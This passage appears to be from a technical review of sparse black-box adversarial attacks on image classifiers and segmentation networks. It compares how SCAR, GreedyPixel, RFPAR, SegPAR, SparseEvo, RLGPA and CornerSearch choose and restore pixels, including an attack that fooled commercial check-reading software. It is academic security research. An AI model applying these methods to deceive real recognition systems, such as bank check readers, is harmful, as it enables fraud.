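SCAR, by Balkanski and colleagues, is a growing attack for black-and-white images. Its basic version, Vanilla-SCAR, repeats a full greedy scan to find the flip that lowers the true class's probability the most. One scan of an MNIST digit takes 784 queries, an eighth of what trying eight colours at each pixel would take. Seven flips or fewer fooled a convolutional network on 80% of the digits, but seven scans take about 5,500 queries.

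SCAR avoids most of these scans. Pixels next to a useful pixel are often useful too, and a pixel that would have helped in one round often still helps in the next. After each flip, SCAR therefore first tests only the eight neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that did well in the previous round. If flipping one of them lowers the true class's probability by at least 0.1, SCAR flips it and skips the full scan. Otherwise, it scans all the pixels on a boundary between black and white and flips the best one, even if the probability falls by less than 0.1.

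The boundary rule makes the changes harder to see, since a stray black dot on a white background stands out more than a slightly thicker pen stroke. It also shortens the scan, but it can increase the number of flips by ruling out better pixels elsewhere. The shortlist can also increase the number of flips by missing better pixels. If a neighbour lowers the probability by 0.12, SCAR accepts it without checking whether a distant pixel would have lowered it by 0.4.

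On handwritten digits and letters, SCAR changed slightly more pixels than Vanilla-SCAR and used far fewer queries. SimBA, another growing attack, picks pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers the true class's probability. It used very few queries but succeeded on only about 40% of the digits and 65% of the letters. More queries didn't help, because it had already used up its pixel allowance on flips that achieved little. Pointwise succeeded on more images than SimBA. It changed fewer pixels than SimBA but more than SCAR.

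The comparison with pruning was closer on images of handwritten numbers with about 50,000 pixels. Pointwise had a high success rate with few queries, and SCAR's advantage was changing fewer pixels. SimBA succeeded on less than 20% of these images because its random flips were spread over several digits.

In the test on printed words, flipping one pixel per word made Tesseract misread about half of them as other English words. For most pixels in the word "idle", flipping that pixel alone raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct reading, which helps explain why choosing pixels at random works badly.

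Balkanski and colleagues also attacked commercial software that banks use to read checks. The software reads the amount in digits and the amount in words separately, so the attack had to make both readings give the same wrong amount. This worked on 19 of 111 checks. When the software was at least 50% confident of both wrong readings, the attack flipped an average of 12 pixels in the digits, using 1,615 queries, and 15 in the words, using 8,757. That is about 140 and 590 queries per flip, far fewer than a full scan of images this large would take.

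SCAR can undo an earlier change by flipping the same pixel again, but it does so only if the second flip further lowers the true class's probability. It therefore removes changes that have begun to hinder the attack, but not ones that are merely no longer needed. In the earlier example with A, B and C, SCAR would never restore A, even though the label would stay wrong, because restoring it raises the margin from −5 to −1. Balkanski and colleagues also prove that for some simple classifiers, the number of flips SCAR needs on most images grows in proportion to image size.

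### Following a list made in advance

GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, works on colour images and starts by ranking the pixels instead of scanning them. The ranking comes from a surrogate, a different network whose parameters the attacker can read. The attack computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin on the original image, sums the absolute values over each pixel's three channels, and sorts the pixels from largest total to smallest. This takes no queries to the target.

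GreedyPixel then works down the list. At each pixel, it queries the target on all eight combinations of moving each channel up or down by the largest permitted amount. It keeps the best of the eight if that lowers the target's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. It stops as soon as the label flips. Each visit takes eight queries, regardless of the image's size.

When Wang and colleagues set no limit on how much a channel's value could change, GreedyPixel succeeded on almost every image. They compared it with BruSLe, a score-based attack that fixes the number of changed pixels in advance and uses Bayesian search to choose which pixels to change. The table's "pixels visited" column is the average number of queries divided by eight, which is an upper limit on the average number of pixels GreedyPixel changed.

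| Target network | GreedyPixel success | Queries | Pixels visited | BruSLe success | Queries | Pixels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 318 | 40 | 98.7% | 367 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.9% | 980 | 123 | 98.0% | 913 | 50 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 100% | 1,620 | 203 | 98.6% | 1,509 | 50 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 99.9% | 477 | 60 | 99.3% | 391 | 50 |

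GreedyPixel and BruSLe used similar numbers of queries, but GreedyPixel had no pixel limit and may have changed up to four times as many pixels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BruSLe changed fewer pixels in the examples they show, but argue that GreedyPixel's changes are harder to see because its surrogate favours edges and textures over plain backgrounds.

### How much does the surrogate help?

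Wang and colleagues tested lists from several sources, with a limit of 20,000 queries and a maximum change of 4/255 per channel. Every version succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images.

| Source of the list | Queries, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradients | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| Best surrogate | 1,997 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Random order | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |

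A black-box attacker can't use the first row. The best surrogate raised the ImageNet success rate by only five percentage points over a random list, while the target's own gradients raised it by 31. Most of GreedyPixel's saving over a full scan therefore comes from accepting any pixel that helps rather than from knowing which pixels to try first.

One likely reason is that networks differ in which pixels they are sensitive to. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* tested sparse attacks that use one network's gradients to change roughly a tenth of an image's pixels. These attacks fooled that network almost every time, but the best of them fooled five other convolutional networks only 20% of the time on average, and five transformers 7% of the time. GreedyPixel checks every change against the target, so a bad surrogate wastes queries but doesn't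 make the image worse.

Even the target's own gradients are unreliable for choosing pixels when a pixel can change to any colour, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* paused sparse attacks on five ImageNet networks partway through and compared the gradient's ranking of unchanged pixels with the actual effect of changing each one. The rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. On two networks trained to resist attacks, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% of the ranking raised the margin on average, although the attacker wants to lower it. The gain of 31 points in the table came from changes of at most 4/255, for which gradients are much more accurate.

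### What happens when the list never changes?

GreedyPixel normally keeps the same list throughout, but it has an option to recompute the list at regular intervals and start again from the top. (The printed pseudocode recomputes it from the original image, which would give the same list every time, so the experiments presumably used the altered image.)

Recomputing the list made the attack less successful. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 100% with a fixed list, 98.8% with a new list every 500 pixels, 91.6% every 300 and 40.0% every 100. With each new list, the attack returns to the highest-ranked pixels, many of which it has probably changed already, so it reaches fewer new ones. When the lists came from the target's own gradients, the success rate with a new list every 100 pixels was still 97.4%. A bad ranking therefore hurts the attack less if the attack eventually reaches the lower-ranked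 pixels.

A second pass through the list can give a changed pixel a new colour, but it can't restore the original one, which isn't among the eight options. Wang and colleagues say that after one full pass, changing any single pixel can't lower the margin further. This isn't guaranteed, because the attack chose the first pixel's colour before changing the others, and a different colour may now be better. Only a pass that changes no pixels would confirm their claim. Even then, some of the changed pixels might be unnecessary.

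Raising the query limit makes attacks on large images succeed much more often. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 4/255, the success rate rose from 60% with 20,000 queries to 89.2% with 50,000 and 98.1% with 100,000.

### Learning which pixels to propose

An attack doesn't need a scan or a surrogate if it can learn which pixels to try from the target's outputs. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which trains a network to make choices that earn a higher reward. The paper's score-based attack is called RFPAR (the "remember and forget" pixel attack).

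1. A small network looks at the current image and proposes a few pixel locations and colours. For a 224 by 224 image, it proposes two pixels at a time. Each channel becomes either zero or the maximum value.
2. The attack makes the proposed changes and queries the target. The reward is the drop in the true class's probability, plus 1 if the label flips.
3. The attack stores the image with the highest reward so far, and trains the network on the rewards.
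4. Once the best reward has stopped rising by more than 5% for three rounds, the stored image becomes the new current image. The attack then erases its memory, resets the network and returns to step 1.
5. It stops when the label flips or after 100 of these cycles.

The first three steps are the "remember" stage. The fourth is the "forget" stage, which discards the network's training and the old rewards but keeps the changed pixels. Each cycle therefore adds at most two pixels.

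The next table compares RFPAR with Pixle, an attack that copies pixels from one part of an image to another. Song and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network and counted changed channel values instead of pixels.

| Network | Success, Pixle | Success, RFPAR | Values changed, Pixle | Values changed, RFPAR | Queries, Pixle | Queries, RFPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
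| ViT-B | 51.4% | 64.1% | 286 | 211 | 728 | 613 |
| ResNeXt50 | 89.1% | 95.3% | 538 | 138 | 663 | 442 |
| RegNetX-32GF | 73.7% | 88.4% | 276 | 164 | 705 | 484 |
| DenseNet161 | 82.3% | 91.7% | 243 | 152 | 625 | 464 |
| MNASNet | 83.7% | 95.0% | 240 | 150 | 607 | 442 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 69.6% | 86.6% | 306 | 213 | 769 | 596 |

If nearly every changed pixel differs in all three channels, RFPAR changed about 46 to 71 pixels per image and used eight to ten queries per changed pixel. GreedyPixel uses about as many queries per pixel, but RFPAR needs no surrogate. However, Song and colleagues did not compare RFPAR with Sparse-RS, a stronger attack.

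Proposing two pixels at once could let RFPAR find a pair that works only together, since it scores both changes by their joint effect. In practice, finding such a pair would take luck, because a 224 by 224 image contains about 1.26 billion pairs, and changing either pixel alone would earn no reward to guide the network towards the pair.

Song and colleagues also tested what the memory and the reset contribute. Storing the best image greatly raised the success rate, while resetting the network without storing anything made almost no difference. Adding the reset to the memory raised the success rate again and reduced the queries on all six attacked networks (from 889 to 442 on ResNeXt50, for example). They think this is because the reset stops the network from repeating patterns that no longer help. They didn't test random proposals with the same memory, so it isn't clear how much the learning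 contributes.

More cycles increase both the success rate and the number of changed pixels. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 on ViT-B raised success from 64.1% to 83.4%, the average number of changed values from 211 to 352, and average queries from 613 to 995. RFPAR has no stage that restores pixels, so a poor choice in an early cycle stays in the final image unless a later proposal recolours the same pixel.

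### When new pixels undo earlier gains

Building up changes this way causes another problem when one image has many labels. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a photograph, for instance as road, person or sky, and the attacker tries to make as many of these labels wrong as possible. Changing one more pixel may cause new errors in one part of the image but remove earlier errors elsewhere.

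*SegPAR* adapts RFPAR to this task for an attacker who sees only the labels. Without scores, the simplest reward is the number of labels that change when the attack adds new pixels. But this count includes labels that return to their original values and labels that change from one wrong class to another.

| Effect on the labels | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Original to wrong | 30 | 40 |
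| Wrong back to original | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong to a different wrong class | 20 | 0 |
| Simple reward | 100 | 40 |
| Corrected reward | −20 | 40 |

The simple reward favours the first proposal, although it leaves 20 fewer wrong labels than before. The corrected reward is the number of wrong labels after the change minus the number before, where "wrong" means different from the network's label on the untouched image. It adds one for each new error, subtracts one for each label that returns to its original value, and ignores switches between wrong classes. (The rewards in the paper also divide by a constant and the number of proposed pixels.)

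This flaw arises when an attack counts changes since the last step instead of progress from the start. The original RFPAR doesn't have it when attacking an ordinary classifier, because its reward falls if the true class's probability rises again.

RFPAR searches the whole image and can use most of its queries on one large or easily fooled region. SegPAR also divides the image by class, using the labels on the untouched picture, and proposes pixels separately within each class's region. Each region has its own reward, so errors in the sky don't affect the reward for changing a pixel on a person.

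*SegPAR* also tests RFPAR with the corrected reward, to separate the effects of these two changes. The table shows the results for one network, DeepLabv3, on street scenes (Cityscapes) and two collections of more varied pictures. The scores are mean intersection over union (MIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the area that the network correctly labels as that class, divided by the area that has that label in either the network's output or the true answer. MIoU is the average over the classes. A perfect network scores 1, and a lower score means a more successful attack. The percentages are the share of pixels changed.

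| Dataset | RFPAR, simple reward | RFPAR, corrected reward | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.176 (4.51%) | 0.210 (3.56%) | 0.101 (3.33%) |
| ADE20K | 0.106 (4.50%) | 0.090 (3.48%) | 0.080 (3.29%) |
| VOC2012 | 0.466 (3.92%) | 0.277 (3.43%) | 0.238 (2.24%) |

On VOC2012, most of the improvement came from the corrected reward. On Cityscapes, the corrected reward alone left the network with a higher score, though the attack also changed fewer pixels. *SegPAR* suggests that new errors are rare when the attack searches a very large image, so the corrected reward seldom gives the learner a useful signal. Searching each class's region separately seems to solve this. A second network, PSPNet, showed the same pattern on both datasets.

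With the corrected reward, the attack rejects a proposal that does more harm than good. The reward doesn't identify pixels changed in earlier steps that the attack could now restore.

### Growing against pruning at 1,000 queries

*SegPAR* also directly compares its attack with two pruning attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo. SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search to decide which pixels to restore. Because each image has many labels, both pruning attacks define success as keeping the share of wrong labels above a chosen threshold, and they restore pixels only while that holds. Each attack had 1,000 queries and received only the labels. DeepLabv3 scored 0.798 on the 100 Cityscapes images before the attacks.

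| Attack | Method | MIoU after the attack | Pixels changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | pruning | 0.433 | 5.72% | 997 |
| SparseEvo | pruning | 0.228 | 5.43% | 989 |
| RFPAR, simple reward | growing | 0.176 | 4.51% | 965 |
| SegPAR | growing | 0.101 | 3.33% | 993 |

Both growing attacks generally did more damage than the pruning attacks while changing fewer pixels. SegPAR did the most damage, shown by the lowest score, in all ten combinations of network and dataset. SparseEvo did more damage than RFPAR in four of the ten, including PSPNet on VOC2012 (0.488 against 0.529) and the transformer SETR on ADE20K (0.270 against 0.285). It changed more pixels than RFPAR in all four, so these aren't clear wins for pruning. On SETR with ADE20K, Pointwise also did very slightly more damage than RFPAR, but it changed more than twice as many pixels.

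The query limit especially hurts Pointwise. At the full Cityscapes size of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 5.72% of an image is about 120,000 pixels. If Pointwise restores at most one pixel per query, it can restore no more than 1,000 of them within the limit, so its result is still almost entirely the noise it started with. The comparison shows that growing works better when queries are scarce, but it doesn't show what pruning could achieve with enough queries to finish.

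"Sparse" also refers to many more pixels here. SegPAR's 3.33% would be about 70,000 changed pixels on a full-size image, compared with a few dozen for RFPAR on ImageNet.

### Going back to replace earlier changes

*STROKE* (2026) describes a score-based attack that revises its early choices, although it adds thin rectangles instead of single pixels. It first adds one rectangle at a time, trying 25 random candidates and keeping the best. It stops adding rectangles once they cover a set share of the image, averaged over the batch under attack. It then removes one rectangle, tries 25 replacements and accepts any that improve the result.

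Replacing earlier choices can correct the mistake in the example with A, B and C. Suppose an attack that may change only two pixels has chosen A and B, which leaves the margin at 3. If it replaces A with C, the margin falls to −1 and the label flips. An attack that can only add pixels would have had to change all three.

With rectangles covering about 1% of an ImageNet picture, the attack fooled VGG-16 on every image, using an average of 231 queries. Within 5,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 90.0% of images, compared with 82.4% for a version of Sparse-RS that moves a single patch. But 1% of a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, many more than RFPAR typically changed. The tests vary the rectangles' shape and colour and the number of candidates, but none includes a version of the attack that never replaces a rectangle, so they don't show how much of its success comes from revising earlier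 choices.

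## Can pruning be made faster when only the label is visible?

An attacker who sees only the label can still use one query to test whether many pixels can return to their original values together. Pointwise restores a single value per query, which is too slow for a photograph. Two later decision-based attacks, SparseEvo and RLGPA, restore groups of pixels.

### How SparseEvo restores groups of pixels

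Vo (2023), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, describes SparseEvo, which *SegPAR* later adapted to segmentation. Like Pointwise, the attack starts from salt-and-pepper noise or, if it is targeted, from a photograph of the target class. A mask v then has one bit per pixel:

$$\tilde{x}_i=(1-v_i)\,x_i+v_i\,x'_i.$$

Pixel i comes from the starting image x′ if its bit is 1 and from the original x if its bit is 0. The attack never searches for colours, and the three channels of a pixel share one bit. A 224 by 224 image therefore needs 50,176 yes-or-no decisions instead of the 150,528 that Pointwise needs.

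SparseEvo ranks masks by a fitness value, where lower is better:

$$g(\tilde{x})=\begin{cases}\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2 & \text{if the label is still wrong}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a targeted attack, "wrong" means the chosen target label. The search works as follows.

1. Make ten masks, each of which restores a different random selection of pixels (0.4% of the image) and keeps the label wrong.
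2. Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one, and combine them by copying each bit from one or the other.
3. Copy the best mask and restore every pixel that the combined mask restores.
4. Restore a further random share of the pixels that are still changed. This mutation rate is 0.1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-10.
5. Query the resulting image. If its fitness is better than that of the worst mask, replace the worst mask with the new one.

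Suppose an image has six pixels and the best mask has restored only pixel 3. One of the two random masks has restored pixel 1 and the other pixel 6. If their combination restores pixel 1 but not pixel 6, step 3 leaves pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 changed. Step 4 might then restore pixel 5, and the query tests whether changing only pixels 2, 4 and 6 is enough.

Under SparseEvo's published rules, this recombination of masks soon stops having any effect, although Vo credits it with much of the attack's speed. Every new mask changes a subset of the pixels that the best mask changes, so whenever the label stays wrong, the new mask becomes the best. After nine successes, every other mask in the population includes all the pixels that the best mask still changes, so combining them with the best mask can't restore any more pixels. In a targeted attack, the ten initial masks together restore at most 4% of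 the image, so recombination can't account for more than that.

From then on, SparseEvo restores a small random group of pixels, checks the label and undoes the restoration if the attack no longer succeeds. This account fits Vo's experiments, in which raising the population from 10 to 50 made little difference, while changing the mutation rate had a larger effect.

Vo also tried a mutation that changed some restored pixels again. In principle, this could let the attack undo a bad early choice, but it performed slightly worse, which Vo attributes to slower convergence. Vo tested this on untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, where the normal version needs only a few hundred queries.

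### SparseEvo against Pointwise

Vo tested the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet18 network and on 200 ImageNet images with ResNet50. The targeted tests used nine target classes per CIFAR-10 image and five per ImageNet image. The table gives the median share of changed pixels as a pixel count. PGD₀, by Croce and Hein, has no query budget because it is a white-box attack. It takes gradient steps and keeps only a limited number of changed pixels.

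| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 984 | 32 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 805 | 26 | 72 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 25 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 50,161 | 2,564 | 306 |
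| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 50,051 | 381 | 306 |

SparseEvo has a modest advantage over Pointwise when the attack starts from noise and a very large one when it starts from a photograph. In the targeted ImageNet attacks, Pointwise can restore at most 13% of the 150,528 channel values with 20,000 queries. If those values are spread at random, only about 0.13³, or 0.2%, of the pixels have all three channels restored. The other 99.8% still count as changed, close to the measured median of 99.75%. Pointwise ran out of queries early in its search rather than getting stuck on a bad set of pixels.

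SparseEvo gets stuck. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the average share of changed pixels was 2.7% after 1,000 queries, 2.5% after 2,000, and still 2.5% after 20,000.

Stopping too early can also distort comparisons between networks. When Vo ran targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and a limit of 2% of the pixels, ResNet50 classified 66.8% of images correctly and a vision transformer 20%. With 20,000 queries, the figures fell to 2.2% and 2.4%.

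Adapting an attack that normally changes the whole image didn't work as a shortcut. Vo modified HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, by adding a step that keeps only some of the changes. After 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the modified attack still changed 94% of the pixels on average, because each new iteration spread changes across the image again.

Access to scores is still a large advantage. On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks limited to 20 pixels, BruSLe succeeded 90.2% of the time with 500 queries. Even with 2,000 queries, SparseEvo changed a median of 26 pixels, so at most half of its attacks met the same limit.

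### Why the groups should shrink

Suppose the starting image has 640 changed pixels, of which ten must stay changed and the other 630 can return to their original values in any combination. The attack divides the changed pixels into 20 groups and tests each with one query. In the worst case, the ten necessary pixels fall into ten different groups. The attack then restores the other ten groups to their original values and divides the remaining changed pixels into 20 smaller groups.

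| Round | Pixels per group | Queries | Pixels still changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 320 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 20 | 10 |

With 640 changed pixels, group restoration takes 120 queries and restoring one pixel at a time takes 640. Both then need ten more queries to confirm that the remaining pixels must stay. Each time the number of changed pixels doubles, group restoration needs one more round of 20 queries, while single restoration needs twice as many queries before confirmation. For 10,240 changed pixels, the totals are 210 queries for group restoration and 10,250 for single restoration.

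Real pixels interact, so the saving is less predictable. If the margin is −0.45 and each restoration raises it by 0.1, the attack can restore any one pixel but no group of five. Restoring a group can also succeed when restoring each of its pixels alone fails, as with the earlier pair.

Vo tested a version of Pointwise that restores several channel values per query and keeps that number fixed. The table shows the average share of pixels still changed in 100 targeted attacks on ImageNet.

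| Values restored per query | After 2,000 queries | After 8,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 94% | 35% |
| 32 | 95% | 54% | 42% |
| 128 | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| SparseEvo | 46% | 8% | 1% |

Groups of 128 start fastest, but groups of eight eventually overtake them. SparseEvo restores a fixed share of the remaining changes, so its groups shrink from about 50 pixels to one or two. It also restores whole pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

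### How RLGPA chooses its groups

RLGPA also sets its group size in proportion to the number of remaining changes, but it counts and restores each colour channel separately. At the standard setting, a group contains 0.2% of the values that are still changed, rounded up. On a 224 by 224 image, the first group has 302 values, and the attack restores one value at a time once 500 or fewer changed values are left. A coarse setting doubles the percentage and a fine setting halves it.

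The attack can form and order the groups in three ways.

- "Primary" sorts the values by how far they are from the original, groups neighbours in that order and tests the smallest changes first.
- "Safe" forms random groups and tests the ones with the largest average change first.
- "Memory" gives each value a score of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s and f count the successful and failed tests that included it. Groups with the highest average score go first.

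A value in a successful test returns to its original and leaves the changed set for good, so s is always zero for the values that remain. The Memory rule therefore simplifies to putting off values that have already been in failed groups.

This matters most near the end, when each group contains only one value. The attack forms and orders its groups again after at most 32 queries, so Primary and Safe can keep testing the same 32 values even if none of them can be restored. Memory moves on to other values, much as Pointwise does by finishing each pass. In the late phase on CIFAR-10, Memory restored 0.46 values per query at the standard setting, compared with 0.04 for Primary and 0.10 for Safe.

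Before each batch of up to 32 queries, a small neural network chooses one of seven combinations of ordering and group size. Its inputs are the number of changes and queries left, how often recent tests succeeded and which combinations worked, but not the image itself. The network learns to estimate each combination's future reward, which depends mainly on the share of tested values that the attack restored. It keeps what it has learned when the attack moves to the next image.

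A simple model explains why the share per query matters. Suppose L values are still changed and m of them must stay. A random group of g values contains none of the necessary ones with probability of about (1 − m/L)ᵍ, so the average number restored per query is

$$g\left(1-\frac{m}{L}\right)^g,$$

which is largest when g is close to L/m. The best group is therefore a fixed share, 1/m, of the remaining changes. RLGPA's targeted ImageNet attacks ended with about 450 changed values in the tests of group size, which suggests a share of roughly 0.2%. The table compares the model's prediction for the first query with the number of queries that *RLGPA* reports for getting down to 0.5% of the values.

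| Share per query | First group | Predicted chance of success | Predicted values restored per query | Queries to reach 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 151 | 64% | 96 | 14,500 |
| 0.2% | 302 | 41% | 122 | 11,500 |
| 0.5% | 753 | 11% | 79 | 15,500 |
| 1% | 1,506 | 1% | 17 | more than 20,000 |

The model ignores interactions and the scheduler's freedom to change the group size, but it puts the four settings in the right order.

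### What RLGPA gained

The next table gives success rates for targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. An attack succeeds if it gets the number of changed values below the limit within the query budget.

| Network | Limit | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5% (153 values) | 1,000 | 90% | 24% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,000 | 95% | 99% |
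| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1% (30 values) | 2,000 | 25% | 61% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.5% (752 values) | 10,000 | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.5% | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.5% | 10,000 | 14.0% | 49.0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.5% | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |

Pointwise never met the 1% limit on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a median of 66% of the values were still changed after 20,000 queries. This is puzzling, because restoring one value per query would leave at least 87% changed if the two photographs differed everywhere. The version tested may have restored several values at once.

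At the standard group size, RLGPA needs about 1,200 queries to get from 3,072 changed values to 30 on CIFAR-10, even if every restoration succeeds. This can explain its poor result after 1,000 queries. *RLGPA* instead links the result to online learning, which improves the scheduler as it attacks more images. Both may contribute, but learning can't reduce the 1,200-query minimum at that group size.

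Counting channels separately also makes RLGPA's lead hard to interpret. SparseEvo restores whole pixels, so its share of changed values equals its share of changed pixels. The values that RLGPA leaves changed could be concentrated in a few pixels or scattered over many. The table converts the median results in *RLGPA* at the larger query budgets.

| Test | SparseEvo, values | RLGPA, values | SparseEvo, pixels | RLGPA, pixels |
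|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 66 | 8 | 22 | 3 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 56 | 26 | 19 | 9 to 26 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 346 | 60 | 115 | 20 to 60 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,054 | 512 | 351 | 171 to 512 |

In the targeted tests, RLGPA changed about half as many values as SparseEvo but may have changed more pixels. In the untargeted tests, RLGPA changed fewer of both. However, SparseEvo did much worse in those untargeted tests than in Vo's experiments, where it changed a median of five pixels on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. If RLGPA is compared with those medians instead, it is also unclear which attack changes fewer pixels in the untargeted setting.

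### How much does the learned scheduler add?

*RLGPA* tests replacements for the scheduler while keeping the same restoration routine, starting images and budget of 2,000 queries. The tests use 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with a limit of 1% of the values.

| How the attack chose the next step | Success | Significantly worse than the trained scheduler? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scheduler | 59% | |
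| Always Memory, standard group size | 57% | no |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | no |
| Random choice | 46% | yes |
| Untrained network | 21% | yes |
| Network reset for every image | 21% | yes |

The comparison with the untrained network makes learning seem more important than it is. An untrained network can keep choosing the same poor combination, so even random choices work better. Always using Memory, which needs no training, does almost as well as the trained scheduler. Learning to vary the group size didn't help, since a scheduler restricted to the standard setting succeeded on 62% of the images.

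The restoration routine matters more than the scheduling. When the attack kept its original groups instead of forming new ones, success fell to 21% and the median number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 128. With the full routine, even random scheduling reached 46% success, compared with 25% for SparseEvo in the main comparison, though the two tests may have used different images.

The network learns something that carries over to new images. *RLGPA* trained it on one set of images, froze it and tested it on 20 others. The median number of changed values fell from 165 with no training to 23 after 40 training images, and the result improved on all 20 test images. But five untrained networks gave very different results, and the best had a median of 29, so part of the gain came from correcting a bad initialization.

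Training also uses queries, which the per-image budget does not include. Forty training images at 2,000 queries each total 80,000 queries. An attacker with only one image to alter would do better with the fixed Memory rule, because a network that starts from scratch on each image succeeds only 21% of the time.

### The starting image still limits the result

SparseEvo and RLGPA can give each pixel or channel only its original value or its value in the starting image. For example, neither attack can turn a grey pixel white if the starting image is black there, even if white is the only value of that pixel that would flip the label. Starting from a different photograph of the target class might allow a much smaller set of changed pixels, but trying ten starting images takes ten times as many queries.

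Results from a white-box attack that can choose any colour suggest how much pruning could still improve. *RLGPA* extended σ-zero, which uses gradients and a smooth approximation of the l0 distance, to targeted attacks for this comparison. σ-zero changed a median of 11 values on CIFAR-10 and 135 on ImageNet, while RLGPA changed 26 and 512. The starting image's colours may not explain the whole gap, because RLGPA may also have restored the wrong values early on or run out of queries.

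Neither attack can undo a successful restoration, so both can get stuck for the same reasons as Pointwise. RLGPA also tests single channel values once 250 or fewer remain, regardless of its setting, so it can miss the same whole-pixel restorations as Foolbox's version of Pointwise.

Neither attack guarantees an irreducible set when its budget runs out. SparseEvo chooses its groups at random, so it may never have tested some of the remaining pixels individually. The median targeted ImageNet result has 381 pixels, so trying to restore each one individually would take 381 more queries, about 2% of the budget. If every attempt failed, the set would be irreducible, though not necessarily the smallest.

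## Do attacks that sample or swap pixels avoid these problems?

Two score-based attacks do not keep early choices fixed. CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, samples a new combination of pixels each time, and Sparse-RS keeps swapping changed pixels for unchanged ones. Both correct many early mistakes but tend to miss pixels that matter only in combination.

### How CornerSearch samples combinations

CornerSearch begins with one full greedy scan and stops if any single change flips the label. Otherwise, it ranks the changes by how much each one raises a wrong class's score relative to the true class's. It makes one ranking for each wrong class and another for whichever wrong class comes closest, which gives ten rankings of 8,192 changes each on CIFAR-10.

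The attack then combines changes from the top N of each ranking, where N is 100 in the main experiments. To build a candidate image with k changes, it draws k ranks, choosing rank i each time with probability

$$P(Z=i)=\frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2}.$$

This is the same as picking two ranks at random and keeping the better one. With N = 100, the top change has a 1.99% chance of being picked on each draw, and the last change has a 0.01% chance. The top half of the list gets 75% of the draws.

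CornerSearch draws 1,000 candidates from each ranking with k = 2, then 1,000 with k = 3, and so on up to k = 50, stopping at the first candidate that the network mislabels. The number of changes grows, as in a growing attack, but the attack reuses only the rankings and carries no pixel over from one candidate to the next.

CornerSearch avoids the mistake in the earlier example, where A looks best alone but B and C work better together. It may try A with B and A with C and fail both times, but it can still try B with C.

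The attack can still miss a pair by chance. If only one pair works and its pixels rank 1st and 2nd in one ranking, 1,000 draws from that ranking have a 54% chance of including it. The chance falls to 18% for ranks 50 and 51, and to 0.006% for ranks 99 and 100. Another class's ranking may give the attack a further chance. If the attack misses the pair at k = 2, it may find the pair at k = 3 along with a pixel that does nothing. The published algorithm returns that image without trying to restore any pixel, so the result may not be irreducible. Restoring each of the three pixels in turn would find the useless one, and would take three more queries.

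These misses seem to have little effect on the averages. Croce and Hein ran the attack ten times on the same CIFAR-10 network, and the median was two pixels every time. The success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.12 percentage points.

### What CornerSearch costs

On CIFAR-10, the attack uses 8,192 queries for the scan and up to 10,000 for each value of k. The total is at most 18,192 if the attack succeeds at k = 2, and 498,192 if it fails at every k up to 50. Repeated greedy scans would need no more queries, so sampling doesn't save queries on small images.

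CornerSearch saves queries on large images. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, it needs only 9,000 queries for each value of k after the scan, so reaching k = 50 takes about 842,000 queries, compared with about 20 million for repeated greedy scans. That is still a lot, and CornerSearch averaged 953 seconds per image on this dataset, compared with 17 seconds for SparseFool, the white-box attack by Modas and colleagues.

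### How CornerSearch compares with earlier attacks

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five other attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset, using the Network in Network models described earlier. The medians cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Access | Success, MNIST | Median pixels, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Median pixels, CIFAR-10 |
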